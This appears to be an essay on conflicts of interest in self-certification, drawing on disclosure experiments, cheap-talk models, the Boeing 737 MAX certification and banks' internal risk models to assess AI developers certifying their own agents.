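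| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Estimators' average error | Estimators' average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' own guesses grew by only about $2.50. The estimators therefore discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their pay also fell, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

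Cain suggests two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who expect people to discount what they hear may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. When the advisers privately estimated the jars' value for a bonus, their estimates were much the same whether or not they had a conflict, so they seem to have known that they were exaggerating. In the company-valuation experiment, by contrast, the advisers' private beliefs had shifted.

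People in the coin experiment generally underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Because of this weakness, Cain and the same co-authors ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when it was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. In a direct replication, advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure, although disclosure had little effect on people's estimates.

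Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always make advice more biased. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure draws people's attention to what others expect of someone in their role. It tended to increase bias when research participants played financial advisers, whom they expected to put themselves first, and to reduce it when they played medical advisers. Among real financial and medical professionals, it typically reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020) reply that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying, whereas bias in medicine is often unintentional.

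Disclosure can fail even when it doesn't make advice worse, because people don't act on it. *Study* (Maderer, 2019), a Carnegie Mellon news release, reports that telling scientific reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change the reviewers' recommendations. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that disclosure reduced people's trust in advice but also made them worry that rejecting it would look like an accusation.

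AI developers would add little by disclosing the conflict, because everyone knows that they sell the agents they certify. To decide how much to discount the certificate in the worked example, a customer needs to know whether the developer certifies 20 or 70 per cent of untrustworthy systems, and can't learn this from a statement that the developer has a financial interest. Sah and Loewenstein report in *Nothing to Declare* that disclosure can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest, but a developer can't avoid this one while it both sells an agent and decides whether to certify it.

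### Cheap talk

Even a developer with accurate beliefs about its system may be unable to convey them. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things.

A standard version of their model fits AI agents quite well. Let *θ* be the amount of autonomy that is best for the customer, from 0 (a person approves every action) to 1 (a person approves none). All values of *θ* are equally likely, and only the developer knows the true one. The developer wants the customer to allow *θ* + *b*, where *b* measures how far the developer's interests differ from the customer's.

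Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the developer wants the customer's estimate to be 0.1 higher. If the customer believed exact reports, the developer would report 0.6. If the customer learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would report 0.7. Each further correction would lead to a larger exaggeration, so exact reports would soon become meaningless.

The customer can still learn something from a vaguer report. Suppose the developer reports only whether *θ* is above or below 0.3. The customer then allows 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose agent is at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. A developer therefore prefers to report "low" when its agent is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. But once *b* reaches 0.25, even this two-way report is no longer credible, and the customer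 learns nothing.

The customer therefore learns less as the two sides' interests move apart, and Cain notes that both sides lose in this model. Crawford and Sobel also assume that the receiver discounts messages correctly. The people in the coin experiment didn't, so real customers may be misled and not just poorly informed.

Certificates have some credibility. A developer that certifies a bad agent may lose its reputation or face a lawsuit, which gives it a reason not to lie. Outsiders can also check some claims.

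### When silence is bad news

If outsiders can check whatever a developer publishes, the developer can withhold a result but not lie about it. Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sceptical buyers should then assume a withheld result is unfavourable.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and buyers at first assume that any developer that stays silent has the average score of 70. The developers with 80 and 90 publish their scores because they are above that average. The average among the others is now 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 55, so the developer with 60 also publishes. Only the developer with 50 stays silent, and buyers can infer that its score is the lowest.

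Buyers can't infer a bad result from a developer's silence if they don't know whether it ran the test. Suppose five developers' agents score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five more developers, whose agents would also have averaged 70, never ran the test. The developers with 70, 80 and 90 publish their results, but those with 50 and 60 stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from the untested developers. Buyers therefore rate every silent developer at about 66, the average for the silent group, which is higher than either hidden score. A developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test.

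A developer that withholds a test result may have a good reason, such as the risk of helping malicious users, but it can also give that reason to hide an embarrassing result. Buyers will also find it hard to notice what is missing and compare scores when each developer designs its own tests and chooses its own pass mark.

These problems suggest that it would help to decide in advance which tests developers must run and publish. Developers would then find it much harder to explain away a missing result.

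### Warnings against a developer's own interest

In the worked example, the developer certifies 70 per cent of untrustworthy systems. Its approval raises outsiders' estimate of the chance that a system is trustworthy only from 80 to 84 per cent, while a refusal lowers it from 80 to 40 per cent. A refusal is more informative because the developer approves most untrustworthy systems and rarely turns down a trustworthy one.

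A careful developer's refusal would lower the estimate further, to 20 per cent. But the lenient developer in this example still refuses 5 per cent of trustworthy systems, and a developer that is keen to sell would probably refuse fewer. If it refused only 1 per cent, a refusal would lower the estimate to about 12 per cent. A warning from an interested party can therefore be better evidence than one from a neutral party.

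A developer's warning about its own model gains credibility only if it really goes against the developer's interest. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model, which makes its warning more convincing than a statement alone.

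But the warning was also good publicity. A model that is dangerously good at hacking is probably good at other programming too, and customers will pay for that. The attention could have been worth more to Anthropic than the sales it gave up, and outsiders can't easily measure either. The restriction also didn't keep similar models off the market for long. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

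Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic's warning about the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. So the warning was more than advertising, but people who doubted Anthropic's motives needed Epoch AI's review to know that.

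The episode is also weak evidence of whether Anthropic would warn customers that an agent was unreliable. The restriction was about what people could do with a powerful model, not whether the model could work safely without supervision. A developer would give much better evidence of honest judgement by warning customers that its agent sometimes deleted the wrong files and that they should keep approving its actions, because that warning would lose sales and bring no prestige.

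### The most optimistic developer releases first

Competition can cause bad releases even if every developer is honest and unbiased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want the best outcome but make honest mistakes about whether the action is a good idea. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is too optimistic.

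Suppose five developers independently assess whether a new kind of agent can safely work without approvals. If it can't, each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it can. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Five careful developers are therefore almost as likely to produce a bad release as one lenient developer with a 70 per cent chance of making the mistake. If all five were that lenient, the chance of a bad release would be over 99 per cent.

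Developers use similar methods and read the same research, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, which makes the effect smaller. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, five developers would pose no more risk than one. They also build different agents, so one may be right to release its agent while another is right to wait. The argument applies best to questions they share, such as whether agents in general are ready to handle payments without approval.

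Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of such a group give weight to the others' judgement instead of relying only on their own. For an AI developer, that would mean asking why its rivals haven't released a similar agent. If they could have but chose not to, the developer has some reason to doubt its own tests. But they may not have finished building theirs, and a developer that wants to be first has a reason to prefer that explanation.

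## Boeing and the certification of the 737 MAX

Most experiments on judgement under conflicts of interest use small payments or imaginary clients. In the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, hundreds of millions of dollars depended on a decision about pilot training by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing employees made most of the safety findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA approved the first model in March 2017. One aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Congressional investigators then obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, so outsiders can see much of what Boeing's employees knew while certifying the aircraft.

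### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created the present system, Organization Designation Authorization. Under this system, a manufacturer selects some of its own employees to inspect and test a design and decide whether it meets FAA rules. The FAA should then review their work, focusing on the riskiest parts, and issue a type certificate if the design meets the minimum standard.

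The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how delegated certification worked at Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its conclusions are harsh, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and presentations. About 1,500 Boeing employees served as "authorized representatives" of the FAA. Boeing appointed them with little FAA involvement, paid them and managed them, but they had a duty to put the FAA's interests first when doing delegated work.

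Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that a representative with a concern first had to try to settle it inside Boeing's own unit. Representatives could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented technical method, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, a check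 the engineer believed had gone.

Delegation grew as aircraft became more complex and the FAA's staff stayed small. Manufacturers' engineers also know their products best, which is why aviation authorities around the world delegate some certification work. By 2018 four US manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions warned the agency that expecting a profit-making company always to make the right findings "contradicts human nature".

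### What the MCAS software did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on the previous 737 and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

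MCAS used readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could wrongly push the nose down. In 2015 a Boeing representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to such a failure, but Boeing kept the design.

Boeing originally intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

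After the redesign Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Its safety assessment classified the MCAS failure as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", which meant the chance of such a failure could be no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing counted the chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions at the time, which it put at 1 in 1,000:

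1/1,000 × chance of system failure ≤ 1/10,000,000

The system could then have a failure probability as high as 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this method non-standard, because the FAA guidance containing the 1-in-1,000 figure was for choosing flight tests. Without that figure, the system would have had to be 1,000 times more reliable. The FAA had set the safety requirement, but Boeing's way of calculating the risk made it much easier to meet.

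In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, it activated four times in about six minutes. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault but landed safely because an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser.

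### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing's safety argument relied on pilots correcting an MCAS malfunction quickly. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree in that time, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. A ten-second delay would allow two and a half times as much movement, unless the software reached its limit first.

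In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it. Boeing said no rule required it to share those documents.

The four-second figure was poorly supported from the start. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it and traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer reaction times, even for events they expected. One slow response in a simulator gave Boeing good reason to run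 more tests, though it doesn't establish how long pilots typically take.

### What simulator training would have cost

Boeing wanted pilots who flew the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The chief project engineer called this a design objective. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on Southwest's orders alone.

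That gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Employees agreed to keep the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that the team had simply decided to keep the name. The committee replied that Boeing had left out the part of the record about what it would tell outsiders.

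Boeing was also under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Managers cut 2,000 hours from one set of avionics tests in 2012 and kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the programme's general manager called an "excitement generator". This suggests that the consequences of a delay were much more visible to employees than those of a possible crash, but it doesn't show that anyone decided to accept a known danger.

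### What the FAA delegated and what it kept

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. These figures come from a timeline published by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the delegated work included the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS. The FAA had first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, but delegated them as the project went on. This was contrary to its intention to delegate low-risk, familiar designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself.

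The FAA kept the other 12 tasks, its own flight testing, and the final decision on the type certificate. It also decided how much training pilots needed, a decision worth a lot of money to Boeing. The FAA officials responsible for training depended on Boeing to tell them what MCAS could do, so Boeing's financial interest affected that decision as well as the work its employees did for the FAA.

FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew about Boeing's redesign, but they didn't tell the officials who dealt with training or those who oversaw Boeing's representatives. Both groups found out only after the first crash.

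### What Boeing's representatives did not report

The House committee documented four matters that Boeing's representatives knew about and, as far as it could find, never reported to the FAA.

| Period | What representatives knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Colleagues planned to play down MCAS as a new function | A representative agreed to the plan |
| 2015–2018 | A test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | At least four representatives knew |
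| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly | A representative raised it within Boeing, which made only minor adjustments |
| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | A representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020 |

In 2016 a representative also questioned how faulty sensor data would affect MCAS, and colleagues dismissed the concern. The representative had judged the risk well, but the process failed because the people who answered the question worked for Boeing and the representative had no duty to tell the FAA. Unbiased representatives would not have been enough to solve this. The FAA also needed a rule requiring representatives to report serious concerns, and a way for them to do so without going through their managers.

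Several of these cases involved no such rule, and the committee acknowledged that not all of them broke FAA regulations. In a letter to the inspector general, DeFazio and Larsen, the two committee members who led the investigation, quoted the FAA's explanation that it took no action against the representatives over the faulty warning because they had followed their approved process.

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. People who feel pressure may still make the right finding, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the fear of reporting meant that the FAA could not treat a lack of complaints as a sign that all was well. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey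 but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

### FAA managers who overruled their own specialists

FAA specialists objected to some Boeing designs. In at least two cases, involving the MAX's rudder cables and the 787 Dreamliner's lightning protection, FAA managers overruled them. The committee called this regulatory capture. Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists, who may demand protection against very unlikely events, so two cases do not prove a general bias.

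In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed responded, and they did so after the crashes, when the agency was being widely criticised. However, 71 per cent of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety.

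The FAA also allowed some exceptions Boeing asked for. It accepted that installing a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritise several warnings at once, would be impractical and expensive on the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described certification as partly a negotiation between the manufacturer and the FAA. Even a regulator with a veto can therefore apply a standard that the company helped to shape.

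### How two official reviews differ

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019, and the DOT Office of Inspector General published report AV2021020 in February 2021. Both found that Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the established process, that the rules for updating old aircraft dealt poorly with new software, and that the FAA hadn't properly understood MCAS.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation of certification work to the manufacturer does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. It attributed the FAA's limited involvement to a shortage of specialists, poor communication and the fact that the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. More direct FAA involvement, it believed, would probably have led to a safer design. The team did not assess whether delegation was desirable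 in general. Most aviation authorities delegate, so its members may have been inclined to see the system as repairable.

The inspector general was more critical of the structure itself, finding that it did not ensure Boeing's representatives were independent enough. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the audit documented managers pressing representatives to approve work without enough time to review it. The inspector general also recommended looking for conflicts of interest where the same engineers finalised a design and assessed it for the FAA. An engineer in that position has to admit their own mistake to reject the design.

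The audit also found that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not list MCAS as one, which helps explain why the FAA did not focus on it. A reviewer who works only from the manufacturer's list can check everything on it thoroughly and still miss the most dangerous change.

### Concealment, inexperience or a shared mistake

The crashes might have had little to do with the conflict of interest. Many people in government with no stake in Boeing's sales also accepted the aircraft, and there are several other explanations for why they did.

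Deliberate concealment explains only part of what happened. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury later acquitted the only pilot to stand trial. But Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, and the agency's own pilots knew about the redesign. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. If his account is accurate, important information was not reaching even the senior leaders of Boeing's own programme.

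Inexperience at the FAA also contributed. Its Boeing office assigned two technical staff to each aircraft programme, and some were new engineers. More experienced reviewers might have asked why a system that could move the stabiliser by itself relied on one sensor. But they would have needed to know about the single sensor, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the main certification documents did not make this clear.

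The four-second assumption is the best evidence for an honest, shared mistake. It came from FAA guidance, and government engineers might well have used it too if they had done all the certification themselves. But Boeing had a test result that contradicted it. A shared assumption explains why Boeing started with four seconds, but not why it failed to tell anyone outside the company about the test. Boeing's financial interest in avoiding simulator training is a plausible explanation, though nobody has shown that it motivated each employee.

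European and Canadian regulators also reviewed and approved the MAX, which is harder to explain by conflicts of interest because they had no reason to protect Boeing's sales. Their approval shows that an assessor can be wrong without having a stake in the result. It is weaker evidence that Boeing's stake made no difference, because foreign authorities normally build on the original regulator's work instead of repeating it. If the FAA doesn't fully understand a system, a second authority that starts from the same documents is likely to miss the same things.

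On this evidence, the conflict of interest gave Boeing a reason not to correct the faulty assumption and to take advantage of the FAA's shortage of engineers, but it did not create either problem.

### The case for delegation

Commercial flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating much of its work. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. Over 20 years, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 per cent. If manufacturers' employees had routinely approved dangerous designs, far more aircraft would probably have crashed.

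That record is good evidence against the strongest claim about self-interest, that the findings of a judge with a stake in the outcome are worthless. It is less useful for judging the system Boeing used, because airlines, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contribute to safety, and many of the aircraft in service were certified before the FAA fully introduced the present system in 2009. The US figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated those flights.

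Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation and do all the work itself. The FAA would also have to recruit many of those employees from manufacturers, and they could lose touch with the newest technology after they left. But the FAA could have reviewed MCAS itself and still delegated dozens of routine tasks.

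### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. HSToday reports that this time the FAA itself made the compliance findings for the design changes. But Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had still inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same question the original certification had gotten wrong.

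The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features, and it approves new representatives individually. The law also allows larger fines for companies that put undue pressure on representatives. These changes directly address several of the failures in the MAX case, though Boeing still employs its representatives.

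Pressure on representatives had continued. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $1.2 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure or interference. That was a small fraction of the discount it might have owed Southwest. A later Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers said the FAA was still investigating the problem.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off, but nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Because this was a manufacturing error, it reveals little about whether Boeing's employees can judge a design, but it did raise doubts about the FAA's supervision of the company. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying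 and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective.

The 2020 law also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the FAA published the panel's report in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. It found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently, and that representatives who worked on the FAA's behalf doubted they could report problems without retaliation. A survey had found similar fears at Boeing more than seven years earlier.

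The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. These certificates cover individual aircraft, whereas a type certificate covers the design. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years from June, and in September it let the company issue some airworthiness certificates again. Boeing's employees and FAA inspectors would issue them in alternate weeks. If the aircraft Boeing approved later turned out to have more defects than those the FAA approved, the agency would have a rare, if rough, measure of how lenient the company was. However, Boeing's staff may be unusually careful while they know that their approvals can be compared with the FAA's.

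### What carries over to AI

Aviation had much stronger safeguards than those that apply when AI developers certify their own agents. Boeing had to meet detailed rules that it had not written alone, and the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft or ground it. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA could at least cite a regulation when under pressure. An employee who objects to releasing an AI agent may have only the company's own safety framework to cite, which the company can change.

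The MAX case also suggests that a veto would not be enough. A regulator that relied on an AI developer to list the important changes in a new model could miss one, as the FAA missed MCAS. The regulator would need to know about unfavourable internal tests, including those that no rule required the developer to run. It would also need to reassess a system after it changes. MCAS became more powerful late in a certification that took almost five years, and AI developers can change an agent's behaviour with an update at any time.

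The closest parallel is Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct the software within four seconds. A developer may similarly argue that an agent is safe because users can stop it, but users tired of approving requests may miss the harmful action. Tests with the developer's own engineers would be weak evidence of how users react if the engineers know what kind of failure to expect. The developer should measure how often ordinary users notice a mistake, and how long they take, while they are busy with other work.

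The comparison is weaker for discovering failures. An air crash is obvious, and investigators can recover flight data and demand documents. Slow damage from an AI agent is easier to miss, and a customer may never learn that other companies have had the same problem. But a developer can withdraw a faulty model within hours and may have a record of every step the model took, whereas the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the first crash while the FAA was still working out what MCAS did.

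## Banks that measure their own risk

We can't tell from one aircraft programme how much Boeing's financial interest changed its findings, because nobody knows what the same engineers would have concluded without it. Banking provides a closer comparison. Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and for several years some German banks did this both for loans where the estimate affected their costs and for loans where it didn't.

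### Why a low estimate saves money

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, not from depositors or other lenders. When borrowers fail to repay, the owners' money absorbs the losses first. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so a bank that takes large risks keeps the profits while others bear part of the losses. Regulators therefore require banks to have a minimum amount of capital.

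The Basel Committee, an international group of banking regulators, writes standards that countries then put into their own laws. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. At a requirement of 8 per cent, the calculation is:

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, however safe the company was. This gave banks a reason to lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest, because those loans required no extra capital. The second agreement, Basel II, let banks calculate the weights with their own models if a regulator approved them. The most important input is the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower will default within a year.

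Suppose a bank lends €100 million and the loan has a risk weight of 50 per cent. The bank needs €4 million of capital. If its model lowers the weight to 30 per cent, it needs only €2.4 million. The bank could use the other €1.6 million to support another €67 million of similar loans, although the first borrower is as likely to default as before.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose to use their own risk models under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007. These 45 banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as regulators approved each model. They also estimated default risk for the loans still waiting to be moved, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

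| Average for the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate (lowest and highest year) | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

When capital depended on the banks' risk estimates, the estimates were too low in every year. They were fairly accurate, or slightly too cautious, when nothing depended on them.

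Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, Behn and colleagues compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default in the same year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. For a typical borrower, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital needed for an unsecured €100 million loan from about €5.2 million to between €5.9 million and €6.1 million.

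The errors were also larger where a low estimate saved more capital, which counts against another possible explanation, that banks were simply more cautious with models regulators hadn't yet approved. Under the Basel formula, a small change in the estimate affects capital most when the borrower looks very safe. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks put the chance of default at 0.06 per cent on average, but the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. Using actual default rates for all the modelled loans would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more for their unsecured part.

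The banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models treated as safer, which suggests that they knew more than they reported. This evidence is weaker because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

It isn't clear that anyone falsified a number. Banks' risk estimates for existing loans did not fall noticeably when those loans moved to the new system. The errors were larger for loans made after the reform, possibly because staff had stopped entering unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a borrower's managers, into the model. The person who set the interest rate could still have taken those doubts into account. A company can therefore understate its risk without any employee lying.

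Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, made a similar comparison using loans that several banks shared. They took quarterly estimates from 15 large banks between 2010 and 2013, covering 7,569 borrowers, and compared each bank's estimate of a loan's chance of default with the median among the banks that had reported one. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median, while another's averaged 69 per cent above it. This method can identify an unusually lenient bank but not a mistake that all the banks share, because the median would be wrong too.

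### When capital runs short

Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital understated risk more, as we would expect if the need for capital drives the bias. When a bank's main capital ratio was 1 percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower. A typical estimate was 0.7 per cent. The link was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, which outsiders know more about.

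The pattern also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't be explained by low-capital banks always being more optimistic about risk. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, so these banks seem to have priced loans using information that they left out of their reports.

Trading risk gives a quicker test, because banks can see their trading gains and losses every day. Banks report a "value at risk", which in its usual regulatory form is a loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, but its losses should exceed that figure just as rarely.

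Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks, covering 2002 to 2013. If a bank's risk estimates were accurate, its trading losses would exceed them on about 0.63 days per quarter, and the actual average was 0.54. But a bank whose capital fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more of these breaches in the next quarter. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when regulators most needed accurate figures, breaches rose to 1.52 per quarter.

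A sudden crisis can make an honestly built model fail and also reduce a bank's capital. Begley and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit all banks at once. They also examined the banks' motives using a rule under which regulators increase a bank's capital requirement and scrutiny once it has had five breaches in a year. A bank that has just passed that threshold already faces much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from further breaches. Such banks had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below the threshold. Some of them may have had worse models, but there is no obvious reason for model quality to drop sharply at the fifth breach.

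The penalty is fairly weak. Under the rules in force for most of that period, a bank's basic capital requirement for trading was three times its value at risk over ten days, and repeated breaches could raise the multiplier to as much as four. Suppose the true value at risk is $300 million, so an honest bank needs $900 million in capital. A bank that reports $240 million needs only $720 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed its reported value at risk about eight times a year instead of two or three. It still needs less capital than the honest bank unless the multiplier rises above 3.75. It also gets the saving immediately, when it may be short of capital, while the penalty comes later.

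### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The positions were so large that the press called the trader behind them the London Whale. Senator Carl Levin's letter to US bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), describes how the traders' office changed the way it measured risk.

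In January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits for four days in a row. Instead of reducing the positions, staff rushed a new model through approval, which they expected to cut the reported risk by 44 per cent. The bank's model reviewers approved it despite unanswered questions, and reported risk fell by 50 per cent on the day it took effect. In the first three months of the year, the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. In May, after billions of dollars in losses, the bank went back to the old model.

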